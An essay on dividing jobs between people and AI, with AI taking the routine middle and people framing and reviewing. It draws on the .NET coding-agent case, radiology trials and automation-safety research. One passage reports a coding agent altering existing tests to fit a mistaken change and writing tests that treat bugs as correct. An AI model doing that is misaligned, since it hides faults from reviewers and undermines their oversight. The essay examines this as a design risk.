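# Giving AI the routine middle of a job and people the start and end

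## What it means to give AI the middle of a job

Many organisations now divide a job into three parts. A person frames the task, an AI system does the part that the organisation judges predictable, and a person checks the result and accepts or rejects it. The predictable part is the *routine middle*, which an AI system can supposedly do without a person involved at each step. The start and end, which people do, are the *edges* of the job. A *handoff* is any point where work passes between a person and an AI system, or between two people, and this arrangement has at least two.

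Giving AI the middle of a job is attractive because AI is fast and people keep the parts that seem to need judgment. It is less clear whether the whole job becomes safer, since errors that a worker used to notice and fix along the way might instead collect at the handoffs. Open-source software is a good place to study this because nearly every step leaves a public record.

### One bug report from start to finish

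The core code of .NET, Microsoft's platform for building software, is in a public repository called dotnet/runtime. Since May 2025, its maintainers have been able to give tasks to Copilot Coding Agent, a cloud-based GitHub system that writes code and proposes changes. In *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026), Stephen Toub of Microsoft counted 878 such proposals, of which the team had merged 535 by late March 2026.

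One of them began when a developer on the team noticed a fault in the code that decodes Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. If the text contained whitespace and the memory set aside for the result was small, the decoder wrongly reported that the destination was too short. The developer filed a report, called an issue, with code that reproduced the fault and a brief remark on its likely cause. That text served as the *specification*, in which a person tells the AI at the start what they want. A few minutes later Toub assigned the issue to the agent.

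The agent found the right place, added the missing condition and wrote a few tests. It submitted these as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer must approve before it enters the code. In the *review*, a person's check of the AI's output before accepting it, the reviewers asked for more tests. The agent added them, and the team merged the change. GitHub describes the same sequence as the product's normal use.

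The same developer later realised that the fault had other variants and reopened the issue, and a second pull request dealt with them. The agent's fix was correct and stayed unchanged, but it covered only the reported case. Toub says this is because the agent "doesn't extrapolate". A programmer fixing the method by hand might have noticed the related cases, though the person who found the bug also missed them at first.

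### Four places where the job can fail

The Base64 report was too narrow a specification, but a specification can also be wrong. Someone had filed an issue proposing that .NET's parser for regular expressions (patterns for searching text) should reject a piece of odd syntax that it accepted. The agent made the change neatly and altered the existing tests to match. Toub caught the mistake when he reviewed the altered tests, which showed him that the old behaviour was deliberate, and he closed both the pull request and the issue. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent also doesn't get corrections added to an issue after it is assigned, because it receives the title, description and comments as they stand at that moment.

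The agent can make mistakes in the middle of a job. When Toub asked it to remove obsolete markers from the whole repository, a job that touched 112 files, it searched only part of the code and missed many of them until he told it to look everywhere. He worries more about tests that treat an existing bug as correct behaviour. Test code made up 65.7% of the lines added by merged agent pull requests, and reviewers naturally take passing tests as a sign of sound work, so faulty tests also make the final review less reliable.

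A *handback* is an unplanned handoff in which the machine meets something it cannot handle and returns the work to a person. Sometimes the machine should hand work back early but doesn't. For example, one task, on how .NET should use a Windows cryptography library, ran to more than 20 commits (saved sets of changes). The agent could not test on Windows at the time, its first attempt was a confusing set of conditions for different platforms, and the result made some compiled programs larger. The pull request was closed without being merged, and Toub concluded that the agent struggles with problems that require architectural judgment. The agent can also raise a problem itself, as it did when it warned against merging its own pull request in an experiment with a new data structure. More often, people step in without waiting for a handback, so they take part in the middle of the job more than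 the plan suggests. They pushed their own code into 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, while about 10% of merged human pull requests received commits from someone other than their author.

The last step is the review, and its basic measure is the *miss rate*, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer accepts. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) tested a related skill, judging whether an AI agent had completed its task. Participants who worked from a chat record judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions, compared with 15 of 23 for those who saw the agent's steps laid out as a workflow. The sample was small, but about a third of the judgments were wrong even with the workflow.

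One cause of misses is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgment or the evidence contradicts it. Another is workload. On one flight in January 2026, Toub opened nine pull requests from a phone, which he estimated created five to nine hours of reviewing for the team. A reviewer can also check carefully against the wrong standard. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a set of design patterns for such work, warns that handing one part of a task to AI speeds up that part but makes it fit the whole less well, and advises people to review the output against the goal of the whole task. The Base64 reviewers asked for more tests but still missed the other variants.

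Such cases don't always show up in outcome figures. Maintainers later reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). Toub cautiously sees no red flags in these figures. Nobody reverted the Base64 fix, so it counts as a success by that measure.

### Splitting by stage and splitting by case

The Base64 job is an example of a *split by stage*, in which AI does the middle steps of every case. In a *split by case*, AI does the easy cases and people do the hard ones.

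The .NET team splits work both by stage and by case. Toub skims incoming issues and gives the agent those that look clear and manageable, and the team usually doesn't give it code specific to Windows or other platforms. Of the agent's pull requests that were no longer open, the team had merged 67.9%, ranging from 84.7% for removing old code to 54.5% for performance work. Because someone had already picked these cases as suitable, we can't tell from the figures what would happen if the team split every issue by stage in the same way.

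The word "edge" makes the two splits easy to confuse because it can mean either end of a job, as it does above, or an edge case, which is an unusual or difficult input. *Hard case* is a clearer name for the second meaning. "AI takes the middle and people take the edges" can therefore describe either split, and a speaker can unknowingly defend one with evidence about the other.

Splitting work by case depends on sorting the cases correctly, because a hard case classed as easy may never reach a person. When work is split by stage, a person sees every case, and the risk is that the specification leaves something out or the reviewer misses a mistake. So a trial showing that AI can pick out the easy cases would be poor evidence that people correct its drafts well.

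Freight companies split a truck's journey by stage. People drive on local roads at either end, and an automated system drives the highway between them. This depends on the highway staying within the system's *operating conditions*, meaning the roads, inputs or case types for which someone has shown the system to work (engineers of automated vehicles call these the "operational design domain").

Medical work can be split between clinicians and AI by stage or by case. In a split by stage, a clinician may take the patient's history, let AI draft the note or report, and then correct and sign it. In a split by case, AI may sort scans so that clinicians can concentrate on the ones it does not classify as normal.

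### Where the idea comes from

Researchers have asked which tasks suit people and which suit machines since early work on air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report for the Air Navigation Development Board, set out what each did better at the time, in a comparison engineers still call the Fitts list.

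| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Long-term storage and apt recall | Deductive reasoning and calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
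| Exercising judgment | |

The list already puts "routine" in the machines' column, but it compares abilities and does not divide a job into stages or a workload into easy and hard cases. It also came with a caveat that the abilities of later machines could not be foreseen, and several entries in the left-hand column are now outdated. In 1962, Fitts himself called the list-making effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

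In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list as a simple theory that captures the main pattern in automation, which is that people automate what machines do better. They also report an objection from the researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who deny that people and computers have fixed strengths. Dekker and Woods argue that giving a task to a machine changes the remaining work and creates new human weaknesses, often unexpected ones.

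The 1951 report already contains much of that worry. Fitts and colleagues urged "great caution" in assuming that people can watch over complex automatic machines and take control when the machines break down. They argued that people with little to do become bored and inattentive, and that a controller who takes over in an emergency must already understand the current and recent traffic. They preferred to have machines monitor people.

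J.C.R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* described a division closer to the present one in 1960. Licklider expected people to set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results while computers did the "routinizable work". But he also wanted "very close coupling" between the two, which is a closer interaction than assigning an issue to an agent and coming back when it has finished.

The current slogan that AI works "middle-to-middle, not end-to-end" seems to come from a tweet by the investor Balaji Srinivasan. *Balaji on AI* (2025), a June post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced the tweet. Srinivasan's essay *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* repeats the line and mentions that some of its ideas had appeared earlier on X. The essay is undated, but Healthcare Economist's *AI Quotation* (2025) quoted from it on 4 August.

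Srinivasan argued that if AI speeds up the middle of a job, business spending moves "towards the edges of prompting and verifying". He made the same argument again in *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026), a podcast from the investment firm a16z. Costs can move to the ends of a job without failures moving there too, so his slogan doesn't settle whether giving AI the middle is safe.

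The sandwich image comes from Every, a media and software company. In its newsletter *You're the Bread in the AI Sandwich* (22 April 2026), the model is the filling and people are the bread. The podcast transcript, *The AI Sandwich*, shows that Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, coined the phrase for a way of working that his colleague Kieran Klaassen had developed for coding agents. Its advocates differ on where the middle begins. The newsletter gives planning to people, whereas Klaassen, in the podcast, would let AI write the plan once a person has thought hard about the problem.

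### Three positions

Supporters of giving AI the middle of a job hold that people should frame the job and judge the result, because human attention is most valuable there, and that AI can be trusted with the work between. Critics answer that this division moves failures to the handoffs, where the person knows least about what happened in between. A third camp wants longer automated stretches and fewer handoffs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of automation, supplies the third camp's central concept, the *AI chain*, which is a run of consecutive steps done by AI in which a person reviews only the last output.

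These camps disagree partly about facts. They differ on whether anyone can tell beforehand which part of a job is routine, and whether a specification can include what the AI needs to know. They also assume different things about how reliably the AI will hand back work that stops being routine, and how many errors the person at the end will catch.

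## The case for giving AI the middle and people the ends

Supporters argue that this division makes the whole job safer in four ways. It keeps AI within tested conditions, saves people's attention for decisions that need judgment, gives each part of the job one owner, and avoids the biases that appear when a person and a machine judge the same thing together. Only the argument about bias has much experimental evidence, most of it from medicine.

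### Staying within tested conditions

An AI system that does a whole job will eventually get inputs that nobody tested it on. If its developers limit it to the predictable middle, they can test it on that work, while people handle the more varied start and end.

Radiologists make a version of this argument. Interviewed in *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025), Nina Kottler of the practice Radiology Partners wants radiologists to validate a tool before they use it. She adds that how much to trust a result depends on how common the disease is among the patients.

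The reliability of a tool's results depends on how common the disease is among the patients scanned. Suppose a tool flags 90% of diseased scans and clears 90% of healthy ones. If 1 patient in 100 has the disease, 99.9% of the scans it clears are healthy, but only about 8% of those it flags are diseased. If 30 in 100 have it, 79% of the flagged scans are diseased, but so are nearly 5% of the cleared ones. The same software might be safe for clearing scans in a screening clinic but not in an emergency department, so its operating conditions have to specify the mix of patients.

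Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, would divide the work in a similar way. He told Orenstein that AI may work best without any human oversight in some screening settings, where a scan is almost certainly normal. For detection and triage, he wants a person to judge what the AI has found.

The argument is strongest where someone can write down and check the conditions, such as "adult chest X-rays from outpatient clinics." "Clear, manageable coding tasks" is much vaguer, and confidence in coding agents rests more on people having seen them succeed.

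### Saving attention for the decisions that need it

Kieran Klaassen trusts AI with the middle of a coding job because of that sort of experience. Every's *Transcript* of his podcast conversation with Dan Shipper describes a four-step method: planning, work, review and a "compound" step, which stores lessons from the job for agents to consult next time. Klaassen found he no longer needed to think about the work step. He says the agent carries out a good plan on its own, sometimes over hours or even days.

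The thinking before the plan still needed a person. Klaassen's colleague Trevin Chow added two earlier steps, one for coming up with ideas and one for working out what the problem is. AI only supports the person in these steps, and after them Klaassen is happy to step away until the end. He disagrees with methods that keep people involved throughout, because stepping away lets people "think harder at the moments where we actually need to think harder".

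Shipper's explanation is that people choose how to frame a problem. If your knee hurts and you decide the answer is a painkiller, a machine can handle everything from there, including the delivery. But the better answer might be to stretch, or to stop running on hard surfaces. Shipper thinks agents will have difficulty changing frames like this by themselves. Such decisions take a long time to show results, and an expert may face the relevant situation only a few times in a career, so a model has little to learn from.

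The mistaken .NET proposal about regular expressions fits this account, since better coding by the agent would not have helped. But the reviewer, not the person who framed the job, rescued it.

Both men admit the human part may shrink. Shipper says agents are already starting to do the beginning of the process. Klaassen imagines AI simulating how a hundred people would react to an idea, and says "maybe even the front step will eventually be fully automated". He still thinks someone has to say yes or no for the result to be their own, and that people will move on to larger questions as AI takes over the smaller ones.

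That is a reason for people to stay involved, but it concerns authorship more than safety. The same is true of Klaassen's last step. By the time he looks at a product, automated tests have already clicked through it, and he is looking for things that feel wrong or could be more beautiful. He may well find a fault that way, but he would be much more likely to find one if he were looking for errors.

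### One owner for each part

The most developed proposal for separating the roles is a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology* by Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research. They object to the usual arrangement, in which a radiologist reads a scan alongside an AI system's findings. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, Rajpurkar says that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves".

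He proposes that radiologists and AI each take ownership of different parts of the work or different types of case. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* quotes the editorial's plan to divide the workflow into "segments best suited to each party's unique capabilities". Because each segment would have one owner, a radiologist would no longer have to decide on every scan how far to defer to the AI. The proposal has three models for dividing the work.

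| Model | Who does what | Kind of split |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | AI prepares the clinical background from the patient's records, then the radiologist interprets the scan | By stage |
| Doctor first | The radiologist begins the diagnosis, then AI writes the report and recommends follow-up | By stage |
| Case allocation | AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest | By case |

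None of these puts AI strictly in the middle. The doctor-first model comes closest, if the radiologist checks the report before signing it. Rajpurkar told Orenstein that case allocation was the most promising, and it is the one that mammography trials have tested.

The models are also less separate in practice than in theory. RSNA gives the example of a trauma centre that uses the AI-first model to review chest X-rays overnight and switches to doctor-first when teaching trainees. If a radiologist interprets X-rays that AI has already reviewed, both have judged the same image, which the proposal is meant to avoid.

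Rajpurkar and Topol present this as a framework to test. They call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes, and Topol says it is too early for a definitive assessment. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the field, since he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which builds systems to detect many conditions in one scan. He thinks results might differ with such systems, because the evidence of bias comes from narrower tools.

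Responsibility is easier to assign when work is split by case. If AI clears a scan by itself, for example, the scan has only one reader. When work is split by stage, each stage has an owner, but there may be no one responsible for how the stages fit together. In the Base64 job, a developer was responsible for the report and the agent for the fix, but neither was responsible for the related faults.

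### Does working together create bias?

Rajpurkar also co-authored the main experimental study behind the argument about bias. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with AI predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that gives a probability for each condition and uses only the X-ray. The researchers scored everyone against a standard set by five experienced chest radiologists.

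Some participants read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The researchers could then compare how the same person read the same X-ray with and without the AI's prediction.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved their estimates closer to its own, but on average did not make them more accurate. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when its prediction was uncertain. Access to the clinical history did make the radiologists more accurate on average.

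To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the two sources. The model uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

*log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)*

An ideal reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. On its own, it wastes good advice but shouldn't make decisions worse. The damage came from a different mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it was based on the same X-ray.

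Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's 30% as fresh evidence will count it in favour of disease, because it is well above the usual 10%. With the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 50%, even though the AI's estimate was lower than the radiologist's own. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of error. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, where an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

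The researchers then used their data to design a rule for assigning each case, based on the AI's prediction, to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI. AI alone did best where it was confident that nothing was wrong, and radiologists did better where it was unsure. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's predictions. For one condition, airspace opacity, the rule assigned radiologists at most 51% of cases, however serious a missed diagnosis was, and they read most of those without the AI's prediction.

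This is good evidence for Rajpurkar's preferred model, with some limits. The rule is a calculation, and radiologists might read differently if they knew AI had kept the easy cases. Agarwal and colleagues also say the result may not hold for generative AI. More importantly for the sandwich, the rule splits work by case, so it provides little evidence about a split by stage.

### Results from other tasks

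The trouble with joint judgment extends beyond X-rays. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare unlike tasks. People with AI scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so most of these studies had people and machines judge the same thing. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate sub-tasks in advance. Those combinations did 0.22 better than the better of the two alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell a benefit from a loss.

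Tasks that involved choosing between options showed losses. Tasks that involved creating something did significantly better, although their gain was not itself statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often contains a lot of routine production, such as filling in the standard parts of a document, which AI can do at least as well as people. This explanation is a guess, but it is very close to the case for giving AI the routine middle.

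People and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one cited experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Perhaps people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, a person at the end of a job adds most when they could have done the middle well themselves.

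Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people and AI together scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, so the problem persists with newer AI.

This time, results were better when people and AI divided the labour, for example by handling different sub-tasks. The 2024 analysis had found no significant difference of that kind. The new finding is the broadest support so far for separating roles, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as exploratory because the experiments that divided the labour may have differed in other ways too. Another reason for caution is that AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

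### When two opinions help

A randomised trial in which people and AI worked together more carefully had a better result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to collaborate. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own, and the other group saw them afterwards. The system also showed the clinician's and the AI's opinions side by side, pointed out where they disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis.

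Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% when they used only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its main results. Neither group of clinicians who used AI scored significantly differently from AI alone.

So overlapping roles don't always waste the AI's advice. An earlier trial used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and found no significant improvement. This suggests the form of the collaboration matters, though the later participants were also more used to such tools. Written cases leave out examining a patient and gathering the facts, and the later trial never tested separate roles, so it can't show which arrangement is better.

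Joint work still had drawbacks. Among clinicians who answered first, seeing the AI's opinion raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases but lowered it in 8%. The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI went second, and 3% of the time when it went first. Everett and colleagues found that this sometimes happened even when the AI was told to disregard the clinician's answers. If someone includes a guess at the answer when framing a job for AI, the AI may repeat that guess.

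In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied the effect of order more closely. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who saw the AI's opinion from the start agreed with it more often than those who committed to their own answer first, whether the AI was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable answers, when the AI was wrong, the first group was right 62% of the time and the second group 66%.

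But the radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI afterward. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the ones where the AI had disagreed with them. Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 91% and 90%, and the AI alone reached 94%.

These results expose a weakness in the argument about bias. A reviewer at the end of a job usually sees the AI's finished work before forming an opinion, as did the radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start. Asking reviewers to work out their own answer first would reduce the AI's influence on them, but they would then be redoing the middle of the job. Separate roles avoid the bias only if nobody rejudges the AI's part. That is possible when AI takes whole cases, but hard to reconcile with having a person check every result.

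Complete separation also loses the chance to combine human and AI opinions. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI systems did better than either kind alone because they made different errors. Pooling separate answers is different from showing one person the AI's answer and asking for a decision, but the result does mean that a second opinion can be valuable if someone finds a good way to combine it with the first. Langlotz thinks the disappointing results are a reason to train clinicians to use AI better, not to keep the two apart.

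### What the case takes for granted

The split lowers risk only if someone can recognise the routine part before the work begins. Agarwal and colleagues' sorting rule relied on the AI's own predictions, which works only if the confident ones are usually right. They had too few X-rays with predictions above 80% to judge how well the AI did on them. Klaassen has no such measure for a coding task and relies on experience.

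The handoff also has to convey accurately what the person wants. Klaassen lets AI turn the early discussion into a plan, so a misunderstanding at that point can pass into everything the agent builds. Some relevant knowledge may never reach the AI. CheXpert, for example, could not use the clinical history that helped the radiologists.

Finally, reviewers must miss few of the AI's errors. Kottler says the people who oversee AI findings must be able to interpret the images independently. An organisation that gives AI the middle of every job will therefore still need people who can do that work, and will have to give them another way to practise it.

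## The case that failures gather at the handoffs

People can only check a machine's work properly if they could do it themselves, but they get little practice when the machine does it every day. This difficulty is the basis of the best-known argument against automating the routine part of a job, which Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about process plants and aircraft cockpits, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. A practitioner's blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies her argument to AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them.

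### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge argued that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to design the operator out, but that designers make mistakes too and leave the operator whatever they can't work out how to automate. The operator's job may then be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", left to people because the machine can't do them, whether or not they suit people. Supporters of giving AI the middle of a job, by contrast, assume that people keep the start and end because those parts suit human judgment.

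Taking over in an emergency is one such task. The operator needs more skill than usual but has had little recent practice and knows too little about the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They had to know the current readings and also work out what the plant was likely to do next and how they would respond. In an emergency, someone who has only watched the automatic controls must act at once, without that understanding.

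Monitoring is also harder than it looks. Experiments found that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Plants can use automatic alarms instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". Even an alert operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it, because the computer works faster and takes more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if the plant brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it's unclear why human judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

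Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A coding agent can similarly hide an existing bug by writing tests that treat it as correct behaviour.

Bainbridge therefore argued that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, because doing the easy parts keeps people practised and informed. Klaassen, who steps away from the routine work to think harder about the rest, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The evidence Bainbridge cited was more mixed. In one study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions around the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things, as Klaassen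 would expect.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) objected more generally to dividing work by MABA-MABA lists, such as the Fitts list, which set out what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Automating one part of a job forces people to adapt their skills and routines in the rest, so Dekker and Woods wanted designers to stop refining such lists and ask how people and automation can "get along together".

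The Base64 bug is an example of such a change. When an agent does the fix, someone has to think of related faults while writing the issue or look for them in the review. Neither task existed in that form before, and a chart of who does what would show only that the agent had taken over the coding. But changed work isn't necessarily worse, and we can't tell from Dekker and Woods's argument whether it will be in a particular job.

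### What gets lost when work changes hands

The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 was an extreme case of a bad handback. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors. The autopilot couldn't work without their readings, so control passed to the pilots, and the flight computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the plane. One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it.

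The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

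The pilots lacked context because they had to work out the state of the plane from a burst of alarms. It was also unclear who was flying it. Both problems can occur in slower work. A coding agent sees the written issue but not the conversations that led to it. After the agent submits its code, the person who wrote the issue and the reviewer may each assume that the other has checked for related bugs. Bainbridge warned that people must know which tasks the computer is handling, or they will have the same trouble as a team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

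A handoff can also lose the reasons for choices. A reviewer sees the code an agent submitted but may not see which alternatives it tried and dropped. Bainbridge thought that if people had to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they could follow, even if those methods were less efficient. Otherwise, someone who disagreed with the result couldn't trace where the disagreement began. In *From Review to Reuse*, people judged AI agents' work better when they could see the steps laid out, which fits her advice.

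Doubts are perhaps the easiest thing to lose in a handoff. A colleague passing on a draft can say which paragraph they weren't sure about, whereas an AI system's draft may read equally smoothly throughout. Some systems report their uncertainty, but the radiologists who saw CheXpert's probabilities used them badly, so the next person may not know what to do with a doubt even when it is passed on.

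### Who takes the blame

Elish's main subject is who gets blamed after such an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her earliest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as planned. Then a relief valve stuck open and let water drain out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had cut corners on testing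 and put off dealing with a clogged pipe.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver. Investigators later found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

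Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses, and press reports and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

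She also found a gap in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. Certification therefore covers the software but not the handoff, so if the handoff goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Reviewers of AI work could end up in the same position. They can reject the work, which gives them more control than the Air France pilots had, but that control means little if they don't have time to use it. If an organisation blames the reviewer for every bad result, it also has less reason to improve the specification or the agent.

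Elish studied a few famous accidents and how Americans assigned blame for them, so her cases can't show how often handoffs fail. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. Failures can gather at the handoffs just because automation has removed most failures elsewhere.

### Keeping people involved in the middle

Many critics would rather keep people involved throughout the job than improve the checks at the end. Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if manual control was impractical. She also discussed reversing the roles, with a person making the decisions and a computer giving advice, catching errors and taking over some of the work when the load is high.

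An experiment with a simulated combat aircraft supports keeping the person active. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer either handled the whole targeting task or only found and identified the target, leaving the pilot to decide whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they made that decision. In a coding job, a similar arrangement might have the agent propose designs and a maintainer choose one before the agent writes the code.

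But staying involved takes time. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer assistance made the whole system perform worse, because the operator still made every decision and also had to check the computer's. An organisation that asks people to follow each step closely could lose much of what it hoped to gain from AI. Bainbridge also thought that a process that is simple and cheap to shut down should do so automatically when something goes wrong, rather than rely on a person.

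### Does more automation make failures worse?

If the critics are right, more automation should improve people's performance on ordinary days and worsen it when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis they published in 2014. It pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The stages of a task are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and the degree of automation is higher if a machine does more of each stage or does later stages.

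For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the rankings matched exactly, and −1 means one was the reverse of the other.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
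| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The figures support the lumberjack effect but measure only how consistent it was, because few of the experiments reported the size of their effects. The researchers instead ranked conditions by whether the differences between them were statistically significant.

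The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the more automated system chose actions rather than only analysing information. The correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. This matters here because an AI system that does the whole middle of a job chooses many actions. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the figure is weak evidence.

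Even if the trade-off is real, the whole job doesn't necessarily become riskier, because that depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose more automation cuts bad results from 4% to 1% of jobs when it works, but raises them from 20% to 60% when it fails. If it fails in 1 job in 100, bad results fall from about 4.2% to 1.6% of all jobs. If it fails in 10 jobs in 100, they rise from 5.6% to 6.9%. With these invented figures, the extra automation reduces bad results overall only if it fails in fewer than about 7% of jobs.

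The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the results applied to skilled workers. They tested licensed nuclear crews on realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a power plant's control room, with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and they did not handle failures significantly worse.

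An earlier presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), listed six studies in more realistic settings, including two by the presenters. None found that more automation significantly reduced situation awareness or performance after a failure, although some hadn't measured both. One of the presenters' studies was less realistic than a test of a full crew in a control room, because most participants were engineers who worked alone.

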